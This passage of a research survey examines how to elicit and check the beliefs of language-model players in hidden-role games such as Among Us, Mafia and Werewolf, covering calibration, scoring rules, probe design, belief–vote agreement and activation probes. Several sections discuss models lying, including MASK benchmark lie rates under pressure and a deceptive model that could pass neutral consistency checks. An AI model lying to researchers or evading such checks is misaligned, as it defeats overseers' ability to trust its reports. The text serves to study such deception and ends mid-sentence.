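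Answers can even be perfectly calibrated and still vary widely. Say Blue starts at one-third for Red and has two independent clues, each of which would by itself move the probability to either 60% or 20%. Whenever a researcher asks, Blue considers one clue, chosen at random, and correctly states the probability it supports. Over many meetings, 60% of the suspects given 60% will be impostors, as will 20% of those given 20%. But when the clues conflict, Blue will sometimes say 60% and sometimes 20% about the same suspect at the same moment. Considering both clues would give odds of

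1/2 × 3 × 1/2 = 3/4,

or a probability of 43%. Here 1/2 is the starting odds, and the two clues multiply the odds by 3 and by 1/2. Blue's calibration is perfect, but no single answer shows what all of its evidence supports.

The Brier score does register this instability. If a player's repeated answers about a suspect have mean m and standard deviation σ, the average penalty is

(m − y)² + σ²,

where y is 1 for an impostor and 0 for anyone else. A standard deviation of 0.10 therefore adds 0.01 to the Brier score, and averaging five independent answers would remove 0.008 of that. Averaging does not recover ignored evidence, however. When both of Blue's clues point to Red, every answer is 60% and so is the average, although the two clues together support 82%.

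Variation between repeats can indicate how uncertain a model is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the base rate, but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score. The models were small (at most 7 billion parameters), but the method would be easy to try in a game. If Blue names Red in four answers out of five, that share may be a better guide to Blue's uncertainty than any of the five stated probabilities.

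Noise matters less when researchers need only averages. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) used stated beliefs to estimate how models weigh missed cases against false alarms. Replacing single answers with averages of five changed these estimates by less than 2%. Comparisons between models in Among Us may be similarly robust, but a claim about what one player believed at one meeting needs repeated answers to the same question.

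### Wording and number format

Early work on stated confidence was encouraging. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) recounts that in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had models rate proposed answers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked models for an answer together with its probability and found the stated probabilities better calibrated than estimates based on sampling. Later studies disagreed about which method was better.

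Small changes of wording seem to have little effect on the confidence that recent large models state. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answered 100 queries under two similar instructions for stating confidence, and the scores under the two instructions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly stable when the words or the scale changed, though less so for models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

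Larger changes in format can make a model's expressed confidence inconsistent. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small models to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and by deciding whether to answer or pass. Correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds two-thirds. Yet when the models stated a confidence of at least 90, they passed 27% of the time.

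Token probabilities also depend on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang took answers that five models had already given and measured the probability of the same words after different prompts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of prompt changed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated. Their token scores cover whole answers instead of a "Yes" or "No", so the effect in Among Us may be smaller. Still, the prompt around the question might partly explain the poor token calibration in Mirakhor's self-play games and the weak agreement between the two formats.

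Models' stated confidence also clusters on a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in answers to factual and mathematical questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers with that rating were correct.

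In a game, this habit could make a small change in the evidence look like a large change of mind if a player's answer jumps from one favorite number to the next. It could also hide a real change if the player stays on the same number. Dai and Wang found that every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, although the improvement was modest. Researchers could test the 0-to-20 scale in a belief probe with almost no extra work.

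### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it states its confidence often improves its calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than others, and ordinary models improved after seeing three examples of such reasoning. But *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident when they judged how confident experts were in statements on climate and health. Looking up evidence helped much more than further reasoning. Players in a hidden-role game have nothing to look up, so very long reasoning might only strengthen a first impression.

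Whether to allow reasoning also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after reasoning as two different quantities, because the model has more to base its answer on afterward. If Blue reasons before voting but answers the probe immediately, as Mirakhor's DeepSeek players had to, the probe may miss the belief behind the vote. But long reasoning inside the probe might produce a judgment that Blue would never have formed during play. The safest choice is to allow the same amount of reasoning in the probe as in the decision it is meant to explain.

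### Asking without disturbing the game

Asking Blue about Red may change what Blue does next, for instance by drawing its attention to a suspect it had ignored. Unlike a person, a language model can be made to forget the question, because it carries nothing from one call to the next except the text that the program resends. MafiaScope asks its questions in a copy of the conversation, so the player that goes on to vote receives exactly the text it would have received without them.

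The method works only if the software keeps the two conversations apart. Karpov and colleagues found no trace of the probes in 113,794 messages from the saved conversations of 471 games. They also ran 240 games with the same set-up, half of them randomly assigned to include probes. The mafia won 84 of 120 games with probes (70%) and 89 of 120 without (74%). The median game lasted three rounds in both groups.

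The difference in the mafia's win rate is −4.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −15.3 to +7.1. The probes may therefore have no effect, but the data are also compatible with their lowering the win rate by 15 points or raising it by 7. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so narrowing it to about three points either way would take roughly 1,700 games in each group. The probes could also change individual votes without changing win rates. The copying is the best reason to consider these probes harmless, and the 240 games are mainly a check for serious software errors.

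A probe that stays in the conversation is riskier. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four older models bid in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. When the prompt also told the models to form beliefs about their opponents, the average bidding error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. The result is exploratory and was not significant in a stricter test that accounted for having only four models.

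Thinking about opponents is a distraction in that auction, but it is most of what players have to do in Among Us. A probe left in the conversation might therefore improve the crewmates' play, and the study would then overstate how well they detect impostors without help.

Experimental economists face the same problem with human subjects. Yamin and colleagues cite experiments by Croson (2000) and Blanco and colleagues (2010) as evidence that asking people for their beliefs can "contaminate" their later actions. Economists can ask after the decision instead, but then the decision may influence the answer. They can also question one group and observe another, but then they can't compare each person's belief with that person's choice. Yamin and colleagues avoid this trade-off by asking the same model for its belief and its decision in separate conversations.

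### Answers from players who know the roles

Red, the only impostor, knows that Blue, Green and Yellow are crewmates, so its honest answer for the chance that each is the impostor is 0%. If Red answers 33% for each, as an uninformed crewmate might, its calibration error is 0.33. This error measures only how far Red's answers depart from what it knows.

Good calibration would not prove that Red was honest. Suppose Red is an impostor in a game with five crewmates and two impostors, so one of the six other players is its partner. If Red gives each of them a one in six chance of being an impostor, it is perfectly calibrated while hiding which one is its partner.

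Pooling the answers of both sides can hide miscalibration on each side. Suppose four players are alive, Red is the impostor, and every player gives each of the others a 25% chance of being the impostor. The three crewmates each judge three suspects, one of whom is Red, so the correct share is 33% and their calibration error is 0.083. Red's three suspects are all innocent, so its error is 0.25. Of the 12 pooled answers, 3 are about Red, which is exactly 25%, so the pooled calibration error is 0. The calibration results for Among Us and Mafia avoid this problem by leaving out the impostors and the mafia. But Karpov and colleagues' measure of shifts in collective suspicion includes all living players, and they note that the mafia's answers may be strategic.

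Red could give a false answer for several reasons. It may lie to protect itself because it expects the other players to see the answer. It may stay in character because its prompt told it to play a deceptive impostor, without considering who will read the reply. Or it may mistake the researcher's question for part of the meeting, since both reach it as text in the same conversation.

The question's wording can also mislead an honest player. In MafiaScope's suspicion ranking, a mafioso who knows that Gray is innocent could truthfully rank Gray first if it takes "suspicious" to mean suspicious to the other players. Asking for the probability that Gray is in the mafia removes this ambiguity.

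Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the question. If Red answers truthfully once the prompt says that only the researcher will see the reply, it was probably lying strategically or confused about the audience. If it answers truthfully only after the prompt tells it to stop playing, role-play is more likely. If it still can't say which side it is on, it may have lost track of its role. Some members of the uninformed majority need the same checks, since a seer in Werewolf, for example, may hide what it has learned to survive the night.

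### Pressure and neutral questions

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what models say under pressure with what they say when asked neutrally. It has more than 1,500 test cases, built around statements whose truth the researchers could check. Each case has a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, and separate neutral questions about the same fact.

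They asked the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief and did not count its statement under pressure as a lie. Otherwise, they counted a clear statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the neutral answer. A language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels in 86% of a sample of 150.

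Among leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but tended to be less honest. These rates may not hold for current models, but the distinction between knowledge and honesty still applies, because a model that gives a false answer in one setting may give the correct one in another.

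Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, in a way meant to take it out of its assigned persona, whether its earlier statements had been true. Its answers agreed with their classification in 84% of cases. This suggests that a model often answers more candidly when it steps outside its role, though GPT-4o sometimes stayed in character.

One of MASK's six categories closely resembles an impostor's position. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the model's instructions privately give it specific facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. These cases need no neutral question because the facts are already in the prompt. Red needs none either, because its prompt states its role.

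Most of MASK avoids obvious role-play and fictional settings, because Ren and colleagues thought these might not trigger genuine deceit. Lying is part of the rules of Among Us, so the rates of lying in MASK do not predict how often an impostor will lie to a researcher. MASK's procedure is more useful, because a game study could ask the same repeated, neutral questions in a copy of the impostor's conversation.

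That procedure still assumes that a model answers sincerely when the question gives it no reason to lie. A deceptive model could give the same false answer to every neutral question and still pass the consistency checks.

### Paying people for honest beliefs

Experimental economists often pay people according to a proper scoring rule. A subject might receive

$10 × (1 − (p − y)²),

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who wants the highest average payment should state their real belief, for the same reason that honesty minimizes the expected Brier score.

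The incentive weakens if people dislike risk. Suppose someone believes an event is 90% likely and values money in proportion to its square root, so each extra dollar is worth less than the last. This person does best by stating about 83%, which gives up some money if the event happens in exchange for a larger payment if it doesn't. An experimenter who took the answer literally would mistake this caution for underconfidence.

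Other stakes can also distort the answer. Blanco and colleagues examined whether people hedge between their decisions and their stated beliefs. Suppose Blue earns money for voting out the impostor and additional money for stating accurate beliefs. After deciding to vote for Red, Blue could understate the probability that Red is the impostor, to earn more for the stated belief if the vote is wrong. Paying for only one of the two, chosen at random afterward, removes this way to hedge.

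*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a result that honest reporting is the best policy under a proper scoring rule if no approval depends on the report. But an impostor may gain by lying if an honest answer could expose it. If it reports a 30% chance of guilt for a player it knows to be innocent, its Brier score for that answer rises by only 0.09, a small penalty compared with losing the game.

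Even when economists pay participants, they can't check a reported belief directly. Yamin and colleagues note that reviews of the field describe validation as difficult because beliefs are unobservable and asking about them may shape them.

### Telling a model that it will be scored

Economics experiments pay subjects according to their scores, but a model given a scoring rule in its prompt receives no payment. The mathematics of proper scoring applies only if the model acts to maximize its expected score, which researchers can't assume.

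Yamin and colleagues tested whether announcing the scoring rule changes a model's answers. They asked for the probability of a medical condition with the usual prompt and with one stating that squared error would determine the score. If the announcement had no effect and the repeats were independent, answers to the two prompts would typically differ by about √2 times the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same prompt.

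| Model | Standard deviation of repeats | Difference expected from repetition | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.16 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.13 | 0.095 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.14 | 0.218 |

Only Llama-4 Scout's answers changed more than repetition alone would explain, and the change does not show which answer was more honest. For the other three models, either the usual answers were already their best estimates or the announcement gave them no reason to answer differently.

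Announcing a score can also make answers less informative. In a game from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model judges over twelve rounds how reliable another player's reports are. With a quadratic score announced in the prompt and no feedback on whether reports were true, a smaller OpenAI model declined to judge in at least 97% of first-round runs and kept its estimate at 50% throughout. An answer of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the report is true, so it is safe but uninformative. Announcing a score in a hidden-role probe could have the same effect on a cautious player.

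Training is closer to payment, because the score then changes how the model behaves in future. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studies a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model honestly states p, its expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − p)p² = p².

Since p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score can remove the incentive to choose the most likely answer, because a less likely answer sometimes has a higher expected reward.

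Scoring rules that reward honesty equally in theory can still produce different forecasters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models on real-world events with five proper scoring rules. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error, while the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at separating events that happened from those that did not. A trained player's calibration may therefore depend partly on which rule its developers chose. A player trained to forecast honestly could also still lie when its role calls for it.

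## Whether players act on the beliefs they state

A player can state stable, well-calibrated beliefs that have no influence on how it plays. Blue might answer 70% for Red whenever a researcher asks, but vote on some other basis. If the stated belief guides Blue's play, it should help predict Blue's votes and other choices.

### When voting against the top suspect is rational

The simplest test counts how often players vote for the suspect they consider most likely to be an impostor, but a sensible player sometimes votes for someone else. Suppose seven players are alive, including Blue and one impostor. Blue assigns a 45% probability of being the impostor to Red, 35% to Green, and 5% each to Yellow and the three remaining players. Three players announce that they will vote for Green, and the other three that they will vote for Yellow. Blue believes them, and a coin toss breaks ties.

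If Blue votes for Red, Green and Yellow tie with three votes each, and the chance of removing the impostor is

1/2 × 35% + 1/2 × 5% = 20%.

If Blue votes for Green, Green leaves the game with four votes, and the chance is 35%. Blue should therefore vote for Green, even though Red is its top suspect.

To predict this vote, a researcher would need to know Blue's beliefs and goals, the voting rule, and what Blue expects the others to do. Goals matter most when the player is an impostor. Red, an impostor, may vote for Green because it knows that Green is innocent. A vote that doesn't match a player's stated belief is therefore only weak evidence that the player doesn't hold that belief, unless the researcher can rule out such reasons or has a test that works without knowing the player's goals.

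### Two conditions for acting on a stated probability

Yamin and colleagues derived a test that does not require knowing the player's aims. They assume only that the player has fixed preferences about which action to take if the event is true and which if it is false, and that it tends to choose the better action. If such a player acts on the probabilities it states, its answers and actions must meet two conditions.

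A player's stated probabilities should be sufficient, meaning that once a researcher knows them, the player's action provides no further information about the truth. Suppose that in every meeting Blue gives each of four suspects a 25% chance of being the impostor, yet the suspect it votes for is the impostor 70% of the time and each of the others only 10%. Blue's stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but Blue evidently votes using information that they leave out.

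The other condition is monotonicity. As the stated probability rises, the player's choices should shift toward actions that are more worthwhile if the event is true. For example, if Blue states a higher probability that Red is the impostor, it should vote for Red more often. Monotonicity is needed because a player who states random numbers and votes at random would meet the sufficiency condition.

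Yamin and colleagues prove that when a player's answers and actions meet both conditions, they are indistinguishable from those of a player who holds the stated beliefs and acts on them. A stricter test would need assumptions about the player's preferences or access to more than its answers and actions.

The sufficiency test still misses some false answers. Suppose Blue says 100% whenever it believes 70%, and 0% whenever it believes 10%. Blue can pass, because each stated number corresponds to exactly one real belief and higher numbers go with higher beliefs. A calibration test would expose the exaggeration. Conversely, the player who says 25% for everyone passes the calibration test but fails the sufficiency test.

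### Results from medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in infants. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. In one conversation the model gave the probability of the condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision to the prediction reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

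| Model | Reduction in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

For the first three models, the stated probability contained most of the useful information in the decision. In some tasks the rest had no practical value. For example, with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, adding the decision to the stated probability did not improve predictions of diabetes.

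Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix the problem. This is to be expected, because recalibration makes each number more accurate but cannot add information the original left out.

The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met the condition and six were compatible with a weaker version of it. Only Llama-4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated it.

A model can fail the sufficiency test without hiding anything. Suppose again that a player has two independent clues about Red, each of which would by itself move the probability from one-third to either 60% or 20%. The player considers one clue when it answers the probe and the other when it votes, and it votes for Red only if the second clue points to Red. Among suspects given 60%, those it votes for are impostors 82% of the time, and those it doesn't vote for are impostors 43% of the time. The player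 fails the test even though its answers are honest and perfectly calibrated. The medical models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated, so some of their leftover information may have arisen this way.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose Blue thinks there is a 50% chance that White will confirm Red's alibi, and would give Red 20% if White does and 60% if White does not. Blue's current probability for Red should then be 40%. On the medical equivalent of this test, the language models were usually much less consistent than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so a model can act on its stated probabilities even if they are inconsistent with one another.

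The test would also be difficult to apply to a hidden-role game because it assumes that an action's value depends only on the action and the truth. The value of Blue's vote also depends on how the others vote. If the others' announcements contain evidence about the impostor that Blue has not fully used, Blue's vote may carry extra information about the truth even though Blue acted on its stated belief.

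### Sixteen questions about one belief

Smolin and Wilder allow for noisy answers by treating each as an imperfect sign of a single underlying belief. They chose 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, positions from Werewolf games, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked nine models 16 separate questions about each case.

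In the Werewolf cases, the model read everything that one villager-side player could see, then answered questions about a named target. Three questions asked how likely the target was to be a werewolf, as a number, a verbal rating and a choice of probability range. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was simply whether to eliminate the target if this were the last vote of the game. The remaining 12 presented four levels of risk in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, the three versions were:

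- vote to eliminate the target if the probability is at least 20%;
- accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the target is a werewolf and loses 1 if not;
- decide whether to eliminate the target, when sparing a werewolf is four times as costly as eliminating a villager.

A player who wants the best average result should switch from "no" to "yes" at the same probability in all three. That probability is a 20% chance of a werewolf, where the bet's average gain is 0.20 × 4 − 0.80 × 1 = 0.

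Smolin and Wilder then fitted one hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case, representing the model's belief. The stated probability varies randomly around this number, and the chance of a "yes" to each decision rises with it. Their equation for decisions is equivalent to

odds of "yes" = (odds of the belief / odds of the threshold)^β,

where β measures how sharply the model switches at the threshold. Take a threshold of one-third, which has odds of 1/2, and let β be 3. A belief of 50% has odds of 1, so the odds of "yes" are 2³ = 8, a probability of 89%. A belief of 20% has odds of 1/4, and the probability of "yes" is 11%. With a larger β the switch would be sharper. These numbers are only illustrative, since the study estimated a threshold and a β for each decision from the models' answers.

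Smolin and Wilder tested whether a belief inferred from some answers could predict the rest. On cases not used for fitting, they used the answers to the three probability questions to predict the 13 decisions, then the decisions to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, while weaker ones scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions.

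The fitted beliefs also helped predict answers to new kinds of question. For the most capable models, predictions remained accurate when the beliefs were fitted using only two of the three ways of presenting risk, or two of the three domains. But the predictions explained less of the variation when Werewolf was the new domain and the belief came only from the probability questions.

### How much one stated probability reveals

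A researcher who interrupts a game will usually ask for one probability, not 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared predictions based on the stated probability alone with predictions based on all the other available answers. For the best models, the single probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance, measured as the amount by which concordance exceeds 0.5. For example, if all the answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the one probability would give over 0.86. This is good evidence for using verbalized probabilities with capable models.

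The weaker models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions less well. Their decisions also depended more on how the choice was presented, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Unwillingness to bet need not be a mistake, since a player may dislike risk.

Smolin and Wilder also repeated the sufficiency test using the fitted belief instead of one stated probability. For the most capable models, decisions contained little information about the truth beyond what was in the fitted belief. This suggests that noise in single answers causes part of the failure in the medical study, although the models and tasks were different. The fitted belief drew on the same decisions being tested, which may have made the test easier to pass.

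Another experiment tested how much a stated belief depends on the reasoning before it. For each of 30 cases per domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate lines of reasoning, and the model stated a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. The answers also predicted the model's decisions better when both followed the same line of reasoning than when they followed different ones.

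This matters for belief probes because a player may reason again from scratch before it votes. If Blue's reasoning in the probe makes Red look guilty and its reasoning before the vote makes Green look guilty, its stated belief and its vote can both be sincere and still differ. A researcher could reduce this problem by letting the player reason about the meeting once, then asking for its belief in one copy of the conversation and its vote in another.

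### Readers instead of players

The models in Smolin and Wilder's study read Werewolf games that other models had played. They had no role to protect, and their answers had no effect on the game. The prompts explained that the questions did not necessarily ask for a good next move. The models were asked to imagine a final vote, which made their decisions easier to interpret because it removed most of the tactical reasons to vote for someone other than their top suspect. But a model that gives coherent answers as a reader might still act on something other than its stated beliefs as a player, for example to avoid suspicion or follow the majority.

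Some of the questions also nearly repeat each other. If a model is supposed to vote only when the probability is at least 20%, it has to estimate that probability to decide, and all the prompts told it to reason before answering. It is therefore less surprising for this decision to match the model's stated probability than for its answer to the simple question of whether to eliminate the target to do so. All 12 decisions with specified risks had thresholds of one-third or less, so they provide little evidence about whether a model treats a 60% suspicion differently from a 90% one.

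The concordance scores are therefore strong evidence that capable models can form a consistent judgment from a game transcript and apply it to different decisions. Testing whether players do the same requires data from the players themselves.

### Votes in Mafia

*MafiaScope* compares each non-mafia player's vote with the suspicion ranking that player gave just before voting, in 30 Mafia games played by DeepSeek. Players voted for their top suspect in 176 of 204 cases (86%), compared with 23.5% expected from random voting. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, even if votes within the same game are strongly related.

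The players' earlier answers cannot have caused the agreement directly, because the software keeps its probes out of the players' own conversations.

Although the players usually voted for the suspects they named, this agreement does not show that their beliefs were correct. Their confident judgments about roles in the same games were often wrong.

The ranking and the vote may also match for a simpler reason than a belief about roles. If three players have just accused Green, a model might rank Green first and vote for Green merely because the name is prominent in the conversation. A harder test would use only votes in which the player's top suspect differs from the group's. If votes still matched rankings in most of those cases, that would be better evidence that the player was following its own judgment.

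How often players vote for their top suspect also varies. In an earlier version of the paper, which Karpov wrote alone, innocent players in 32 DeepSeek games did so in 64.9% of 74 votes (95% confidence interval 54% to 76%), compared with 27.3% by chance. Rankings that players gave after voting matched the vote 95.1% of the time, so players seem to adjust their stated suspicions to fit their votes. A researcher who wants to know what guided a vote therefore has to ask for the player's suspicions before the vote.

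### Predictions made further ahead

Asking too early can also be misleading. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, studied this with the trust game, a standard economics experiment. One player receives $10 and chooses how much to send to a second player, with a larger amount showing more trust. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return.

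Three older models, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, played the sender while role-playing an assigned character. They predicted how much they would send in each of up to six rounds, against a partner that always returned $1, $3 or $5 if it had enough. For most combinations of model and partner, predictions were less accurate for rounds further ahead.

Mannekote and colleagues also asked the models how traits such as age and openness would affect the amount sent, then had them play 50 characters. When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation between the predicted and actual order of each trait's groups was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and zero for the smaller Llama. These medians are rough because they cover only nine traits, and a trait with two groups can only give 1 or −1.

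Showing the models their own stated beliefs before they played raised the correlation in a comparison based on trust rankings from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. In a hidden-role game, leaving belief probes in a player's conversation might similarly make its votes agree with its stated beliefs when they otherwise would not.

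The beliefs in this study are about how a character will behave rather than about a hidden role, and the models are several generations old. But the effect of distance probably matters in hidden-role games too, since a belief stated at the start of a meeting may be out of date by the vote.

### Following a program's estimates in Werewolf

In Gao and colleagues' nine-player Werewolf games, players' actions matched the top suspect chosen by a separate program, which used hand-set rules, only 20.7% of the time. A player who disagreed with the program and acted on its own belief would count as a mismatch. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 86% in Mafia, which measures how often players' votes matched their own answers.

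The two studies also cover different players and decisions. The Mafia figure includes only the votes of non-mafia players, while the Werewolf figure also includes werewolves and actions other than votes. Werewolves know who their partners are, so when the program makes estimates for a werewolf, its top suspect is often that player's own partner, whom the player has good reason to protect. The effect was clear when Gao and colleagues gave the estimates to only one side.

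| Who received the estimates | Top suspect was a werewolf | Action matched top suspect | Games won by the villagers' side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 20.5% |
| Villagers' side only | 49.3% | 37.0% | 25.3% |
| Werewolves only | 89.9% | 9.2% | 31.3% |
| Everyone | 68.6% | 20.7% | 39.0% |

The same difference in knowledge inflates the program's accuracy. When everyone received the estimates, the top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time, but this average includes estimates for the werewolves, who know each other's roles. On the villagers' side, the top suspect was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random choice among the eight other players at the start of the game. Averaging the two one-sided results equally gives 69.6% accuracy and a 23.1% match, close to the figures for all players together. The pooled figures are therefore a poor measure of how well villagers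 could detect werewolves or how often they followed the program.

Villagers also had little reason to follow the program's first choice exactly. When only their side received the estimates, real werewolves were given an average probability just 0.043 higher than everyone else. If the top suspect has a probability of 40% and the next 38%, the second is almost as likely to be a werewolf. Gao and colleagues tried a prompt that pushed players harder to follow the estimates. The rate at which players matched the program's first choice rose only from 25% to 28%, and the villagers' side won 36.2% of 80 games instead of 41.2%, a difference well within chance.

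Estimates can affect whether a player acts, even when they don't determine the target. The witch, a special role on the villagers' side, can poison one player. Without the estimates, witches used the poison in 29 of 200 games and hit an innocent player 22 times. With them, witches used it in 11 of 200 games and hit an innocent player 4 times. They poisoned seven werewolves in each case. If the estimates caused this change, they did so mostly by discouraging witches from poisoning innocent players. Counting how often targets match the estimates would miss this effect.

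It remains uncertain why the villagers' side won more often with the estimates, because the estimates may have changed the players' behavior in ways unrelated to their content. Gao and colleagues suggest giving players shuffled estimates in the same format. If the villagers' side still won more often, the information about particular players could not be the reason. The content would be shown to matter if the real estimates led to better results than the shuffled ones.

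### What agreement adds to calibration

A researcher who wants to use stated beliefs to explain play needs to test agreement, which compares a player's answers with its choices, rather than calibration, which compares them with the truth. A player can produce calibrated answers by counting suspects and then vote for entirely different reasons. Mirakhor's probes in Among Us collect both the probability that each player is an impostor and the intended vote, so the same kind of data could support both tests. Among suspects given similar probabilities, a researcher could check whether those the player votes for are impostors more often than the rest. If they are, the vote contains information that the stated belief does not.

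Agreement between stated beliefs and votes is only a correlation. To show that a belief affects a vote, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the vote changes too. Karpov's earlier version of the *MafiaScope* paper describes a small experiment of this kind, which restarted a recorded game from just before or just after a mafia player accused a villager called Gray. The other players voted Gray out in four of the five continuations that kept the accusation, and in two of the five where the speaker could say something else. Suspicion of Gray at the time of the vote was also higher when the accusation was kept. Five games per version are far too few to establish an effect, and the accusation could have changed the votes other than through the stated beliefs. But the method would suit larger experiments, especially if researchers changed one piece of evidence at a time.

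Agreement between a player's stated beliefs and its votes also cannot show that the player is sincere. Suppose Red, the impostor, tells the researcher that Green is probably the impostor and then votes for Green. Red's answer matches its vote, but Red knows the answer is false. In the earlier batch of Mafia games, mafia players voted for the top suspect in their own rankings in 70% of 30 votes, about as often as innocent players did. They may have been lying, or ranking players by how suspicious they looked to others. No rate of agreement can distinguish these explanations, but varying the question or looking for a different estimate inside the model might.

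## Evidence from inside the model

If a model's parameters are public, researchers can look for its beliefs without asking it. They record the numbers the model computes while it reads the game and test whether they can tell from those numbers whom it suspects. They can then compare the result with the model's answer and its vote. But a model may hold information that doesn't affect what it does.

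### Decoding a belief from activations

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a series of processing blocks then adds information from the preceding text to each vector. For example, the vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sport, then lose the features of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Anything in the conversation that affects the first word of Blue's vote has to reach the vector at the last token of the prompt, so researchers often examine that vector.

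To decode a belief about Red, they save this vector at the same point in many games, together with Red's true role. They then fit a linear classifier, which interpretability researchers also call a "probe", although it asks the model nothing. The classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.3, the sum is

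0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.3 = 0.8,

and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Real vectors have thousands of entries, so a classifier can fit its training games by picking up coincidences. Researchers therefore measure its accuracy on games they left out of the training.

High accuracy on those games shows that the activations contain information about Red's role, but not that the model uses it. The activations may also record how many words Blue has spoken, and a classifier could decode that count even if the count had no effect on Blue's vote.

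The training labels cause another problem, because a classifier trained on true roles learns whatever best predicts those roles, which need not be what Blue believes. Suppose Red's lie has convinced Blue that Green is the impostor, but the activations still contain traces of the evidence against Red. The classifier might pick out Red while Blue names and votes for Green. Calling the classifier's output Blue's real belief would then be misleading. Games in which a player was fooled are therefore especially useful for checking what a classifier measures.

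### Decoded beliefs in three games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, decoded beliefs from three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They define an "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate of a hidden fact that a linear classifier can extract just before the model acts. Their definition leaves open whether the model uses that estimate. The models played three kinds of game:

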